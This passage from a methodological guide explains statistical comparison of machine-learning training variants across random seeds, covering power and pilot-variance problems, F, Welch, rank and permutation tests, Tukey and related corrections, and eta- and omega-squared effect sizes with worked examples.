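With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as in the running example, gaps of half, one and two standard deviations are about 2, 4.5 and 9 points. With five runs, a test usually detects a 9-point gap but misses a 4.5-point gap nearly three times out of four. With 20 runs, power rose to .86 for a gap of one standard deviation, but even with 50 runs it was only .69 for a gap of half a standard deviation.

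The shape of the distribution changes these figures somewhat. For five runs and a gap of one standard deviation, power was .23 when scores clustered around two separate values and .40 when they had a long upper tail. The choice of test can matter more. With three runs per variant, the Mann–Whitney test had zero power however large the gap, because its smallest possible p-value at that size is .10. The bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, appeared far more sensitive than Welch's test, with power of .46 against .27 for the same five runs, but it also produces too many false positives with so few runs.

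Colas and colleagues also trained two algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on the running robot. The mean scores differed by 0.93 standard deviations. They estimated that 10 to 15 runs of each would give a power of .80, but their table gives only .55 for ten runs, even with a slightly larger difference. Planning for 20 runs of each is safer.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* is an example, with a five-seed test whose estimated power was .33. Its method trains vision models on the hardest scenes that a search can find. The noisy task was to estimate which way each part of a curved surface faces, and the score was the largest error, in degrees, that an extensive search could provoke. Four of the five seeds scored between 19.1 and 28.3 degrees, and the fifth scored 44.3. Mainly because of that run, the comparisons with three of the four baselines gave p-values of .056, .15 and .15.

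The fifteen-seed repeat, which did reach significance, found an effect of nearly the same size. The new method's mean error was again 27 degrees. Ordinary training's error was 1.62 times as large (1.63 in the first experiment), and the next-best method's was 1.35 times as large (1.40 in the first). The result became significant because there were more seeds, not because the method did better. The researchers ran the repeat because the first result wasn't significant, but the repeat's p-values are low enough to leave a wide margin for that.

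Rules of thumb for the number of seeds don't account for the size of the gap between systems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* calls ten seeds a practical minimum and thirty comfortable. For a gap of one standard deviation, ten seeds give a power of .55 and thirty give about .97. For a gap of half a standard deviation, even thirty seeds give a power of less than .50.

Studies can use far more seeds when each run takes little compute. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, compared ten language models in five strategy games. Their power analysis showed that the share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off at about 150 seeds, and they used 300. Each run was a single round of a game between already trained models. For systems that learn over 300 rounds which model to use, they could run only one seed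 per matchup.

### When the pilot misjudges the spread

All these calculations need a value for σ, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. With three pilot runs of one variant and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is below the true variance in 63% of pilots, below half of it in 39% and below a quarter in 22%. The required number of runs is proportional to the variance, so about four in ten of these pilots lead to fewer than half the runs the experiment needs. For a gap of one standard deviation, cutting 16 runs per variant to 8 lowers the power from about .80 to .46.

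Pooling the spread within several variants gives a more reliable estimate of the variance, provided their true spreads are similar. With three runs per variant, pooling three variants instead of using one reduces the chance of estimating less than half the true variance from 39% to 19%.

Five pilot runs are better than three but still risky. Colas and colleagues calculated that the standard deviation from a five-run pilot is 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, a team whose estimate was 40% too low would choose 7 runs per algorithm when it needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many teams can do for the whole experiment.

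Some pilots also miss rare runs entirely. In the fifteen-seed vision experiment, two of the new method's runs had errors above 40 degrees. If that is the true rate, a five-run pilot would include no such run about half the time, making the method look much more consistent than it is.

Researchers can avoid the compute needed for a very large pilot by planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the estimate itself. An 80% upper bound is calculated so that it exceeds the true variance in 80% of pilots. For normally distributed scores, it equals the pilot variance multiplied by ν/χ², where ν is the degrees of freedom of the estimate and χ² is the 20th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

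| Pilot | Degrees of freedom | Factor for the 80% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of one variant | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 runs of each of three variants | 6 | 2.0 |
| 5 runs of each of three variants | 12 | 1.5 |

If the fifteen runs of the example serve as a pilot for a new experiment, the variance estimate of 20 is replaced by an upper bound of about 31. Planning for true means of 66, 70 and 74 then requires 11 runs per variant instead of 8. With a three-run pilot of one variant, using the bound would multiply the number of runs by about 4.5, so a few more pilot runs can easily save more runs than they add.

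Knopov and Shvai tested the remedy on a thousand trained copies of a small image classifier. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs for each of two groups, calculated the sample size from the pilot and then drew fresh runs for the final test. The final test was for equivalence, but the pilot causes the same problem there. In one setting, 12 runs per group would have given a power of about .80. Two thirds of the pilots gave a smaller number, and the actual power was .66. Using the 80% upper bound raised the power to .80. In a second setting, which required 33 runs per group, the bound raised it from .60 to .78.

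The extra power required more runs. The average, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 in the first setting and from 77 to 121 in the second. The bound exceeded the true variance in only 61% of pilots, rather than the 80% expected with normally distributed scores, because a minority of seeds did much worse than the rest and pilots often missed them. Ten pilot runs contained none of the worst 5% of seeds 60% of the time. Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, since reusing them makes the sample size depend on part of the data being tested.

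### When compute allows only three runs

A team with a fixed budget can instead calculate what difference it could detect. With the example's standard deviation of 4.5 points, a t-test of two variants has a power of .80 for a gap of about 14 points with three runs of each. The gap falls to about 9 points with five runs, 6 with ten and 4 with twenty. Three runs can be enough if the effect is very large compared with the noise, as in the comparison of VEP-RL with DAPO, where the methods differed by more than nine standard deviations. If the true gain is only one standard deviation, a test with three runs of each variant will probably miss it.

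When a team can train only a few models, dropping a variant is often the best choice. Suppose the team can train nine models, and the true means of variants A, B and C are 66, 70 and 74. Training each variant three times gives the omnibus test a power of .31. Training only A and C, one five times and the other four, gives a t-test a power of about .63, and a significant result shows which of the two is better. The team has to decide which variant to drop before it sees any scores. If it trains all three and then tests only the best against the worst, the p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

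Another option is to narrow the claim. The team can compare only the models it has trained, with test questions as the unit of analysis, and make no claim about other seeds. It can also train smaller models or train for less time, and use the compute saved to run more seeds. The conclusion then applies to that scale, and the experiment hasn't tested whether it extends to the full-size system.

If the team wants to keep all three variants at full size, it can report the results descriptively, giving all nine scores, the means, and the differences with their intervals, without using a test to claim that any variant is better. If the nine runs had the same spread as the example, the 95% interval for the difference between two variants would extend about 9 points either side of the observed value. An observed gain of 4 points would then be compatible with anything from a true loss of 5 points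 to a true gain of 13. The next team could still use the scores as part of a pilot.

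## Running the omnibus test and finding which variants differ

Most teams apply the classical F-test and, if it is significant, test individual pairs of variants. Other omnibus tests make weaker assumptions and may give a different result for the same scores. Some methods for comparing pairs don't need an omnibus test.

### What the F-test assumes about run scores

The classical F-test assumes that runs are independent, that scores are normally distributed around each variant's mean, and that the spread of scores is the same for every variant. Independence matters most. In the earlier example, counting 20 episodes per run as separate observations raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 43%. Reinforcement learning scores often violate the other two assumptions.

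Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a normal distribution, to each set of 100 scores. Only about 32% of the sets passed. Some of the others had a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes heavy-tailed or two-peaked scores in several settings.

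The F-test can still be valid when scores fail a normality test, because it compares means, and the mean of several runs is closer to normal than the score of one run. With 100 runs, the Shapiro–Wilk test also detects departures too small to matter. Frane (2019), in *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control*, simulated a million experiments for each of several score distributions. With three equally good groups of five, pairwise tests after a significant F-test produced a false positive in 4.6% to 5.0% of experiments, whether the scores were normal or mildly non-normal.

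A score distribution with two peaks is a bigger problem. If 30% of runs fail, five runs of a variant will include no failures 17% of the time and three or more failures 16% of the time. Two equally good variants can then have very different means, although the failures also increase the spread within a variant, which lowers F.

Testing five scores for normality can't settle whether they come from a normal distribution. With so few scores, the test misses most moderate departures from normality, and a sample without a failed run won't show the second peak that failed runs create. If the team also uses the result to choose its next test, the false-positive rate of the whole procedure no longer matches that of either test it chooses between.

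*The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, chooses its test by looking at the sample, using Welch's t-test when both groups look roughly normal and the Mann–Whitney test when one group has no variation. Each group has 12 episodes from three seeds, but episodes with the same seed are often identical, so some groups may contain only three distinct scores, which is too few to judge the shape of a distribution. The paper is right, however, to give no p-value when neither group varies.

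Equal variance is harder to defend than normality, because changing a component often changes the variance. Tanaka and Mahmood found that adding LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a network, made PPO's results more consistent from run to run but hardly affected SAC's. A team comparing PPO with and without LayerNorm should therefore expect unequal variances.

The F-test averages the variants' variances, so its result doesn't depend on which variant is noisy. Suppose the means of A, B and C stayed the same but their variances were 50, 5 and 5 instead of 20 each. The average variance would still be 20, and F would still be 4.00. A t-test using that average gives p = .015 for C against A and p = .18 for C against B. Using each variant's own variance instead gives p-values of about .06 and .02, so the evidence of a difference is now stronger for C against B.

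### Four omnibus tests on the same fifteen scores

Welch's F-test extends Welch's t-test to three or more groups. It uses each variant's own variance, sⱼ², and gives more weight to means that the data determine precisely:

- wⱼ = nⱼ/sⱼ² and w = Σⱼ wⱼ
- M′ = Σⱼ wⱼMⱼ/w
- L = Σⱼ (1 − wⱼ/w)²/(nⱼ − 1)
- F = [Σⱼ wⱼ(Mⱼ − M′)²/(k − 1)] / [1 + 2(k − 2)L/(k² − 1)]

The degrees of freedom are k − 1 and (k² − 1)/(3L). In the running example, each weight is 5/20 = 0.25 and L is 1/3. The numerator is 4.00, as in the classical test, and the denominator is 1.083, so F(2, 8) = 3.69 and p = .073. The three observed variances are identical, but the test still allows the true variances to differ, so it has four fewer denominator degrees of freedom than the classical test.

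The Kruskal–Wallis test replaces the scores with their ranks from 1 to 15 and measures how far apart the variants' average ranks are. A permutation test keeps the scores but shuffles them among the variants in every possible way, then counts how often the shuffled data give an F at least as large as the original. There are 756,756 ways to divide fifteen runs into three labelled groups of five, and about 38,000 of them give an F of 4.00 or more.

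| Test | What it compares | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical F | Means, with one shared variance | F(2, 12) = 4.00 | .047 |
| Permutation | Whole distributions, using F as the measure | F = 4.00 | .050 |
| Kruskal–Wallis | Ranks | H = 5.54 | .063 |
| Welch's F | Means, with separate variances | F(2, 8) = 3.69 | .073 |

At α = .05, the classical test is significant, the permutation test is at the threshold, and the other two are not significant. The data are the same in every row, so a team that picks its test after seeing the p-values can choose its conclusion.

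Delacre, Leys and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Parametric Assumptions Seriously*, recommend Welch's F as the default. In their simulations, the classical test gave too many false positives when variances differed, even with equal group sizes, and far too many when the smallest group had the largest variance. Welch's test kept the false-positive rate closer to 5% and lost little power when the variances were equal. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) give the same advice for two groups. But the smallest groups in the 2019 simulations had 10 observations, and Delacre, Leys and colleagues warn that Welch's test doesn't control false positives for skewed scores when groups have fewer than about 50.

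Colas and colleagues used simulations with smaller samples to compare tests for two algorithms. With three runs of each algorithm and a true gap of two standard deviations, the ordinary t-test detected the difference 47% of the time and Welch's 37%. With five runs of each, the figures were 79% and 77%, so for two variants Welch's test then has almost as much power as the ordinary t-test.

Colas and colleagues also measured how often each test found a difference between algorithms with the same true mean or median. When at least one distribution was skewed, both t-tests could have false-positive rates of about 10%, regardless of the number of runs. With two-peaked distributions, the rates were slightly above 5% for fewer than ten runs. Welch's rate was always a little below the ordinary t-test's. The bootstrap test had a high rate unless there were more than 40 runs. They recommend Welch's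 t-test, with a threshold such as .01 when the distribution is in doubt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats similar results from the same team's 2018 experiment as a warning about calibration in one study rather than a reason to prefer one test everywhere. The same caution applies here because the rates depend on the simulated distributions.

Rank tests, which textbooks often recommend for non-normal scores, did badly in the same simulations when the two distributions had different shapes. The Mann–Whitney test had a high false-positive rate when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and the rate rose as runs were added. A rank test measures how often one variant's runs score higher than the other's, which may not agree with the difference in means. Suppose one variant scores 80 in 70% of its runs and 40 in the rest, while another always scores 70. The first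 scores higher in 70% of comparisons but has the lower mean, 68.

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) uses the Mann–Whitney test on 50 or 100 runs per method because some methods crash early on some seeds and the score distribution of its baseline, SAC, has several peaks on one task. The test is robust to extreme scores, but because the distributions differ in shape, a significant result shows only that one method's runs tend to score higher than the other's.

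Permutation tests have a similar limit. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) explain that these tests keep the false-positive rate at or below α for any number of runs if the null hypothesis is that the score distributions are identical. If the null hypothesis is only that the means are equal, the guarantee holds only as the number of runs becomes large. A significant result from five runs could therefore reflect a difference in spread rather than in means.

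### The smallest p-value a test can give

Rank and permutation tests calculate p by counting possible arrangements of the scores, and with few runs there are few arrangements. With three runs each of two variants, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to the first variant. If the variants are equally good, all 20 are equally likely. In the most extreme result, every run of one variant beats every run of the other. This occurs in 2 of the 20 arrangements, one for each direction, so a two-sided Mann–Whitney test can't give a p-value below 2/20 = .10.

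For the sign-flip test described earlier, the minimum p-value with n pairs of runs is 2/2ⁿ. For Kruskal–Wallis, three variants of three runs each have 9!/(3!)³ = 1,680 possible arrangements. Six of these separate the variants completely, one for each order, so the minimum p-value is 6/1,680 = .0036.

| Runs per variant | Mann–Whitney, two variants | Sign-flip, paired runs | Kruskal–Wallis, three variants |
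|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .10 | .25 | .0036 |
| 4 | .029 | .125 | .0002 |
| 5 | .008 | .0625 | below .0001 |
| 6 | .002 | .031 | below .0001 |

These limits affect much published work. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed 18 papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning that used a popular set of simulated robots, and found that 11 had only three to five runs.

All three VEP-RL runs scored at least 2.5 points above all three DAPO runs. The unpaired t-test gave p = .0003, but a Mann–Whitney test would have given .10, because it uses only the fact that the two sets don't overlap. The t-test also uses the size of the gap, but its small p-value depends on the assumption of normality, which can't be confirmed with three runs per method.

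For settings with three shared seeds, *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) reports a sign test beside the t-based interval. It states that the lowest possible p-value is .25, which occurs whenever the same method wins on all three seeds, so readers know that a p-value of .25 isn't evidence that the methods perform alike. Du's non-significant three-seed results aren't evidence of this either. Du presents them as deliberate caution, but the test would not have reached significance even with a gain of 50 points.

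A test can have a low minimum p-value and still have little power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, compares systems on eight cases with a sign test, which counts only wins and losses. The minimum p-value is 2/256 = .008, but seven wins and one loss already give .070. Only eight wins or eight losses are significant at the .05 level, so the true false-positive rate is 0.8% instead of 5%. A system that wins 90% of such cases has only a 43% chance of winning all eight. An early draft of the paper had wrongly described the minimum p-value as a statement of power.

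Some software approximates p-values instead of computing them exactly, and the approximations are poor for small samples. For three completely separated groups of three, the Kruskal–Wallis statistic is H = 7.2. The usual chi-square approximation then gives p = e^(−3.6) = .027, more than seven times the exact value of .0036. A team with so few runs should use the exact version, but it still can't use Mann–Whitney tests to find which variants differ, because the p-value for a pair can't fall below .10, however far apart the variants are.

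The ranked t-test, which applies an ordinary t-test to the ranks, can instead produce too many false positives. When two sets of three runs don't overlap, it gives p = .02, although equally good variants show this separation in 10% of experiments. Colas and colleagues found high false-positive rates for this test with fewer than five runs.

They found the same for their permutation test and advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs. However, their version rejected the null hypothesis in 12% of simulations with three runs per algorithm and a gap of half a standard deviation. An exact two-sided permutation test could never have rejected it, because its smallest possible p-value with that many runs is also .10. The warning therefore seems specific to their implementation.

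### Whether the omnibus test should come first

If all the variants are equally good and a team tests every pair at α = .05, the probability of at least one false positive is about 12% with three variants (three pairs) and nearly 20% with four (six pairs). This probability is called the familywise error rate.

Fisher's solution was to test pairs of variants only if the omnibus F is significant, using ordinary t-tests at α = .05. If all the variants are equally good, F is significant in only 5% of experiments, so the familywise error rate can't exceed 5%.

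With three variants, the gate also works when some of the means differ, as Frane explains case by case. If all three true means are equal, the gate limits false positives. If exactly two are equal, only one comparison can produce a false positive, and its own threshold limits the rate to 5%. If all three differ, no comparison can produce a false positive.

With four variants, three may be equal while the fourth is very different. This is common in ablation studies, where researchers remove one component at a time and one removal may ruin the system. The ruined variant makes F significant almost every time, and three uncorrected tests among the equal variants then bring the familywise error rate back to about 12%. The rate rises with the number of variants. *Multiple Comparisons*, a textbook chapter, cites Hayter's 1986 calculations that it can reach about 29% with six groups.

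Tukey's method doesn't require a significant F-test first. It sets a margin that the gap between the highest and lowest of k means would exceed in only 5% of experiments if all the true means were equal, and applies that margin to every pair. No other pair can have a larger gap, so the familywise error rate is 5%.

Requiring a significant F-test before using Tukey's method makes the procedure too strict. In 10,000 simulated experiments on four equal groups, the familywise error rate was 5.0% for Tukey's method alone and 4.2% for Tukey's method after a significant F (*The omnibus F-test may be ignored if you use multiple comparison procedures*, a 2017 blog post). The stricter procedure will also miss more real differences. In comments collected in East Carolina University's *Pairwise Comparisons*, the psychologist T. A. Ryan traces the habit of running F first to a time when Fisher's method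 was the only one available.

The two approaches can also give conflicting results. With the example's spread and five runs per variant, Tukey's margin is 7.54 points. If A and B had tied at 67.7 and C had scored 74.6, F would still have been 4.00 and significant, but Tukey's method would have found no differing pair, because the largest gap, 6.9 points, would have been inside the margin. If the means had instead been 66.2, 70 and 73.8, Tukey's method would have found a difference between A and C, which were 7.6 points apart, but F would have been 3.61 with p = .059. A team that ran Tukey's test only after a significant F would have missed that difference.

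The omnibus test is still useful when the question is whether a factor matters, for instance whether prompt format affects the score. Fisher's method also has an advantage with exactly three variants. In Frane's simulations with five observations per group and one mean a standard deviation above the other two, its familywise error rate was 4.1%, compared with 2.0% for Tukey's. Both rates are below the permitted 5%, and Fisher's method detects more of the real differences. However, Tukey's method provides confidence intervals that always agree with its tests, and Fisher's does not. Tukey's is therefore usually the better choice for a team that will report the size of each difference, despite its slightly lower power.

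For four or more variants, Hayter proposed a fix that still requires a significant F before comparing pairs. The team then applies Tukey's method with the critical value for one group fewer. The CBU statistics Wiki notes that this controls the familywise error rate for all pairs and is slightly more powerful than Tukey's own method, but only if the team stops when F is not significant.

### Which of A, B and C differ

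In the running example, the mean square within variants is 20 and each variant has five runs. The critical value for Tukey's method comes from the studentised range distribution and is 3.77 for three groups and 12 degrees of freedom. Multiplying it by √(20/5) = 2 gives the margin of 7.54.

| Comparison | Difference | Tukey's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | 4 | −3.5 to 11.5 |
| C − B | 4 | −3.5 to 11.5 |
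| C − A | 8 | 0.5 to 15.5 |

The only significant difference is between A and C. Both intervals involving B extend from a small loss to a large gain, so the result doesn't show that B matches either A or C.

Bonferroni's correction is simpler and works with almost any test. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Welch's t-test comparing C with A gives t = 8/√(20/5 + 20/5) = 2.83 with 8 degrees of freedom and p = .022. Multiplying by three gives .067, which is not significant. Pooling the variance across all three variants leaves t unchanged but raises the degrees of freedom to 12, so p is .015 and the corrected value is .046, which is significant.

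Holm's method detects more differences than Bonferroni's when several are real, and it still keeps the familywise error rate at or below α. It compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, Holm's method changes nothing, because the first step is the same as Bonferroni's and the other two p-values are far too large.

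The evidence that C beats A therefore depends on whether the three variants have the same spread. If a team had good reason to assume equal variances before the experiment, it can report a significant difference. Otherwise it should use separate variances, and the result narrowly misses the threshold. In both cases C appears to be better, but its advantage is very uncertain.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

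A team can gain power by testing only the comparisons it needs. If B and C are modifications of A, the team may want to know only whether each improves on A. Dunnett's method, which is designed for this, works like Tukey's but considers only the differences from one shared group, so it needs a smaller margin. With four variants, it makes three comparisons instead of six.

If the team planned a single comparison from the start, such as C against A, it can test that without correction. It can also plan a contrast, a weighted sum of the means whose weights add up to zero. For example, the contrast (B + C)/2 − A compares the average of the two modified versions with the baseline. The difference is 72 − 66 = 6 points, with a standard error of √(20 × (1/5 + 1/20 + 1/20)) = 2.45, which gives t(12) = 2.45 and p = .031. This is evidence that the modified versions are better on average, but it doesn't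 show that B on its own is an improvement.

The next table shows how large a difference between two variants must be to reach significance under each plan.

| Comparisons planned | Shared variance | Separate variances |
|---|---|---|
| C against A only | 6.2 points (t-test) | 6.5 points (Welch) |
| B and C, each against A | 7.1 points (Dunnett) | 7.8 points (Welch with Bonferroni) |
| All three pairs | 7.5 points (Tukey) | 8.1 points (Games–Howell) |

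Games–Howell is a version of Tukey's method that estimates each group's variance separately. The 8-point gap between C and A is significant under every plan except the last.

These smaller margins are valid only if the team chose the comparisons before seeing the scores. A team that looks at the means and then tests only the best variant against the worst has in effect searched all the pairs, so it needs Tukey's margin. Planned tests still need correction if there are several. Ryan argues that the chance of an error depends on how many tests a team runs, not on whether it planned them, and that planning helps only by reducing that number.

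Recent papers show how teams define the set of tests. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* compares five methods with the same SAC baseline and treats the five tests on each task as one family. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* uses one-sided tests of whether its new language-model design improves on each of three alternatives. A team must also choose one-sided tests in advance, because they halve the p-value when the difference goes the expected way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), on reinforcement learning with random rewards, averages the checkpoints within each phase and seed for some comparisons. It counts training seeds as the observations and applies Holm's correction within seven families of 10 to 150 tests.

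A plan can also allow for extra runs. With Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop, a team applies a permutation test after each batch of runs and stops once the result is clear or a fixed maximum is reached. AdaStop divides α among the planned looks at the data and controls the familywise error rate over all pairs or over comparisons with one system. With six looks at five runs each, the threshold at the first look is .05/6 = .0083. If the team is comparing only two systems, the difference can be significant at that look only if their scores don't overlap, which gives p = .0079.

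On one simulated robot, AdaStop found a difference between SAC and PPO after five runs of each. On another, it found no difference after the full 30 runs of each. Mathieu and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing equally there, but a non-significant test can't show that. They recommend setting the maximum to at least 30 runs per system because, with a lower maximum, the test may give wrong results about the means.

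When comparing a few variants with a baseline, it is usually best to give every variant the same number of runs and go straight to the comparisons with the baseline. Dunnett's method is suitable if the variants are likely to have similar spreads, and Welch's t-tests with Holm's correction if they are not. Tukey's method or Games–Howell is the better choice for ranking all the variants.

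## Reporting how large the difference is

A significance test doesn't measure how large the difference between variants is, so many papers report η². The psychologist Jacob Cohen set the usual benchmarks, calling an η² of about .01 small, .06 medium and .14 large. The running example's .40 is well above his benchmark for a large effect, but Cohen's benchmarks describe the true effect, and an η² calculated from a handful of runs can be far above the true value.

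### How large eta-squared is when nothing differs

Suppose A, B and C were equally good. Their observed means would still differ somewhat, because each is an average of only five runs, and η² counts those chance differences as variation between variants. The total variation has N − 1 = 14 degrees of freedom. If the variants are equal, each degree of freedom accounts for the same share of the variation on average, and two of the 14 lie between variants. The average η² is therefore 2/14 = .14, which is Cohen's mark for a large effect. In general:

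average η² with no true difference = (k − 1)/(N − 1)

The table gives this average for three variants, along with other properties of η² at each sample size.

| Runs per variant | Average η² with no true difference | Chance of η² above .14 with no true difference | Smallest η² significant at .05 | Smallest η² significant at .005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .25 | 64% | .63 | .83 |
| 5 | .14 | 40% | .39 | .59 |
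| 10 | .07 | 13% | .20 | .32 |

Comparing more variants raises the average η² that occurs when none of them differ. With four variants and three runs each, that average is 3/11 = .27.

*Investigating Confidence Intervals for Effect Sizes in One-Way ANOVA* (Abeykoonge, 2026), a master's thesis in psychology, provides a check by simulation. With three groups that had equal true means and normally distributed scores, η² averaged .137 over 1,000 simulated experiments with five observations per group, and .072 with ten. The formula gives .143 and .069, which match these averages within simulation error. The averages hardly changed when the scores were skewed or uniformly distributed.

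### Why eta-squared and p carry the same information

For three variants, a short calculation gives the probability that chance alone produces an η² above any value x. Let W be SS within divided by the true run-to-run variance σ². Then η² exceeds x whenever SS between, also divided by σ², exceeds Wx/(1 − x). If the variants are equal and scores are normal, SS between/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which exceeds a value t with probability e^(−t/2). W has a chi-squared distribution with N − 3 degrees of freedom and is independent of SS between. Averaging over W gives:

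P(η² > x) = E[e^(−Wx/(2(1 − x)))] = (1 + x/(1 − x))^(−(N − 3)/2) = (1 − x)^((N − 3)/2)

The p-value is this probability at the observed η²:

p = (1 − η²)^((N − 3)/2)

This is the shortcut that gave p = .047 for the example. Readers who know there were three variants and fifteen runs can calculate p from η² or η² from p. The formula is longer for other numbers of variants, but each figure still determines the other. Adding η² = .40 to F(2, 12) = 4.00 therefore restates the same evidence on a different scale.

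Solving the formula for η² gives the smallest value that can be significant, 1 − α^(2/(N − 3)), which was used to calculate the last two columns of the table. With three variants and five runs of each, η² has to be at least .39 to be significant at .05, nearly three times Cohen's mark for a large effect. With up to 14 runs of each, every result that is significant at .05 is also "large", so describing a significant difference as having "a large effect size" adds no information.

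This link between η² and p holds only for the classical F-test. *FlowGenesis* (2026), a study of neural networks that organise their own structure, uses Welch's ANOVA but calculates η² and ω² from the ordinary sums of squares. It labels both as descriptive, which is sensible because neither corresponds to the Welch test. In the running example, Welch's test gives p = .073 while η² remains .40.

### Omega-squared and epsilon-squared

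Two other measures subtract the amount that chance adds to the variation between variants:

- ε² = (SS between − (k − 1) × MS within)/SS total
- ω² = (SS between − (k − 1) × MS within)/(SS total + MS within)

MS within is the mean square within variants, which is 20 in the example. Chance is expected to account for 2 × 20 = 40 of the between-variant sum of squares of 160, which leaves 120. This gives ε² = 120/400 = .30 and ω² = 120/420 = .29, compared with an η² of .40.

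A reader can also calculate ω² from a published one-way F-test, using a formula that Kroes and Finley give:

ω² = (k − 1)(F − 1)/((k − 1)(F − 1) + N)

For F = 4.00 with three variants and fifteen runs, this is 6/21 = .29 again.

Okada (2013), in *Is Omega Squared Less Biased?*, simulated a million experiments for each condition and found that ε² had the smallest bias of the three, although statisticians had long considered ω² the least biased. However, ω² had the smallest root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance from the true value and includes both bias and random scatter. The estimates of η² varied least from one experiment to the next but were too high on average.

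With very few runs, random scatter affects the estimate more than the choice among η², ε² and ω² does. If the population η² is .35, as in the earlier power calculation, and each variant has five runs, the sample η² would average .44 over many repeats, ε² .34 and ω² .33. All three would have a root mean squared error of about .20. The corrections in ε² and ω² remove nearly all of the bias, but a single estimate could still easily be off by .20.

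In a 2015 blog post, Lakens shows that the bias in η² can lead a power analysis to recommend too few participants. With four groups of 20 people and a true η² of .059, the observed η² averages .094. A power analysis based on .094 recommends 112 participants, which gives 57% power, when 180 are needed for 80%. Lakens compares using η² to taking a flight from New York to Amsterdam and landing in Berlin. A reader replied under the post that the difference in performance was much less severe, and Kroes and Finley also call the comparison a bit of an overstatement. With three variants and five runs, the bias is substantial, so ω² or ε² is better to report.

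Researchers still rarely report either. Kroes and Finley searched a psychology database for publications from 2019 and 2020 and found 454 that mentioned η² or partial η² and 18 that mentioned ω² or partial ω². They attribute this partly to software, since SPSS, a widely used package, did not offer ω² until 2020, and partly to the appeal of the larger values that η² gives.

### Estimates below zero

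Both corrected measures are negative whenever F is below 1. With three equally good variants and five runs of each, that happens in 60% of experiments. The true share of variation can't be negative, so many researchers report zero instead. Lakens recommends reporting the negative number, as do Kroes and Finley, who add that the paper should explain that it means no effect was found.

The reason to keep negative values is that the correction works only on average. If the variants are equal, ε² averages exactly zero over many experiments because the negative values balance the positive ones. With five runs per variant, replacing every negative value with zero raises that average to .057. Someone combining results from many papers that did this would find a small effect where there was none.

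Abeykoonge's simulation probably makes this mistake of replacing negative estimates with zero. The thesis advises reporting negative estimates as they are, but none of its own were negative, and the formulas it gives would have produced some. With five observations per group and no true difference, the thesis finds a remaining bias of .054 for ε² and .051 for ω². The ε² figure is close to the .057 that replacing negative estimates with zero would produce, so it isn't evidence that the corrections fail.

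Liu's *Bias Correction for Eta Squared in One-Way ANOVA* proposes estimating the bias by bootstrapping, partly because ε² can be negative. But the usual bootstrap correction subtracts the average excess in the resampled data, so the corrected estimate can also be negative when the observed means are almost equal.

An F far below 1 can also reveal a problem with the analysis. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) tested whether the choice of seed affected its results, using 278 cases under each of 50 seeds. It reports F(49, 13850) = 0.285 and η² = .001, and concludes that its method is highly stable. These figures give an ω² of −.0025, which is close to zero, but independent observations would almost never produce such a low F with so many degrees of freedom. F is probably this low because the same 278 cases appear under every seed, so differences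 between cases inflate the error term. Treating the cases as blocks would have given a more sensitive test of the seeds.

### Partial eta-squared and shared seeds

Treating the five seeds as blocks left ordinary η² at .40 but gave a partial η² of .71. Both are correct, but they are shares of different totals. Partial η² leaves the variation between seeds out of its total, though anyone training the system will still encounter that variation.

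Kroes and Finley discuss the equivalent choice in psychology, where each person takes part in every condition, and give three reasons for keeping differences between people in the total. Applied to seeds, the reasons are:

- Effect sizes should be comparable across designs, and an experiment with separate seeds for each variant can't remove seed variation.
- Differences between seeds are a real part of the variation in scores.
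- With one run per variant and seed, the residual combines random noise with any tendency of particular seeds to suit particular variants, and the analysis can't separate them.

Their formula for ω² in such designs keeps the seed variation and gives .32 here. The version that removes it gives .53.

Partial η² also has a higher chance level in the blocked analysis. With 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, it averages .20 when the variants are equal. It can still help with planning another experiment with shared seeds, because that experiment's power depends on the residual variation. Partial η² and η² are identical in a one-way ANOVA without blocks, but in other designs readers need to check which one is reported. The R package effectsize reports partial η² by default, according to its guide, *Effect Sizes for ANOVAs*.

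### Confidence intervals for effect sizes

A confidence interval shows how little fifteen runs reveal about the true η². The standard method uses the noncentral F distribution and its noncentrality parameter λ, as power calculations do. *Beyond the F test* (2004) presents intervals of this kind as exact for designs with equal groups, given the usual assumptions of normal scores and equal variances. The calculation finds the values of λ that are compatible with the observed F and converts them with a formula given in *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019):

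population η² = λ/(λ + N)

The lower limit of a 90% interval is the λ (about 0.06) at which an F of 4.00 or more would occur 5% of the time. The upper limit is the λ (about 20.6) at which an F of 4.00 or less would occur 5% of the time. Converting these limits to η² gives an interval from .004 to .58, so the choice of variant may explain anywhere from almost none to more than half of the variation.

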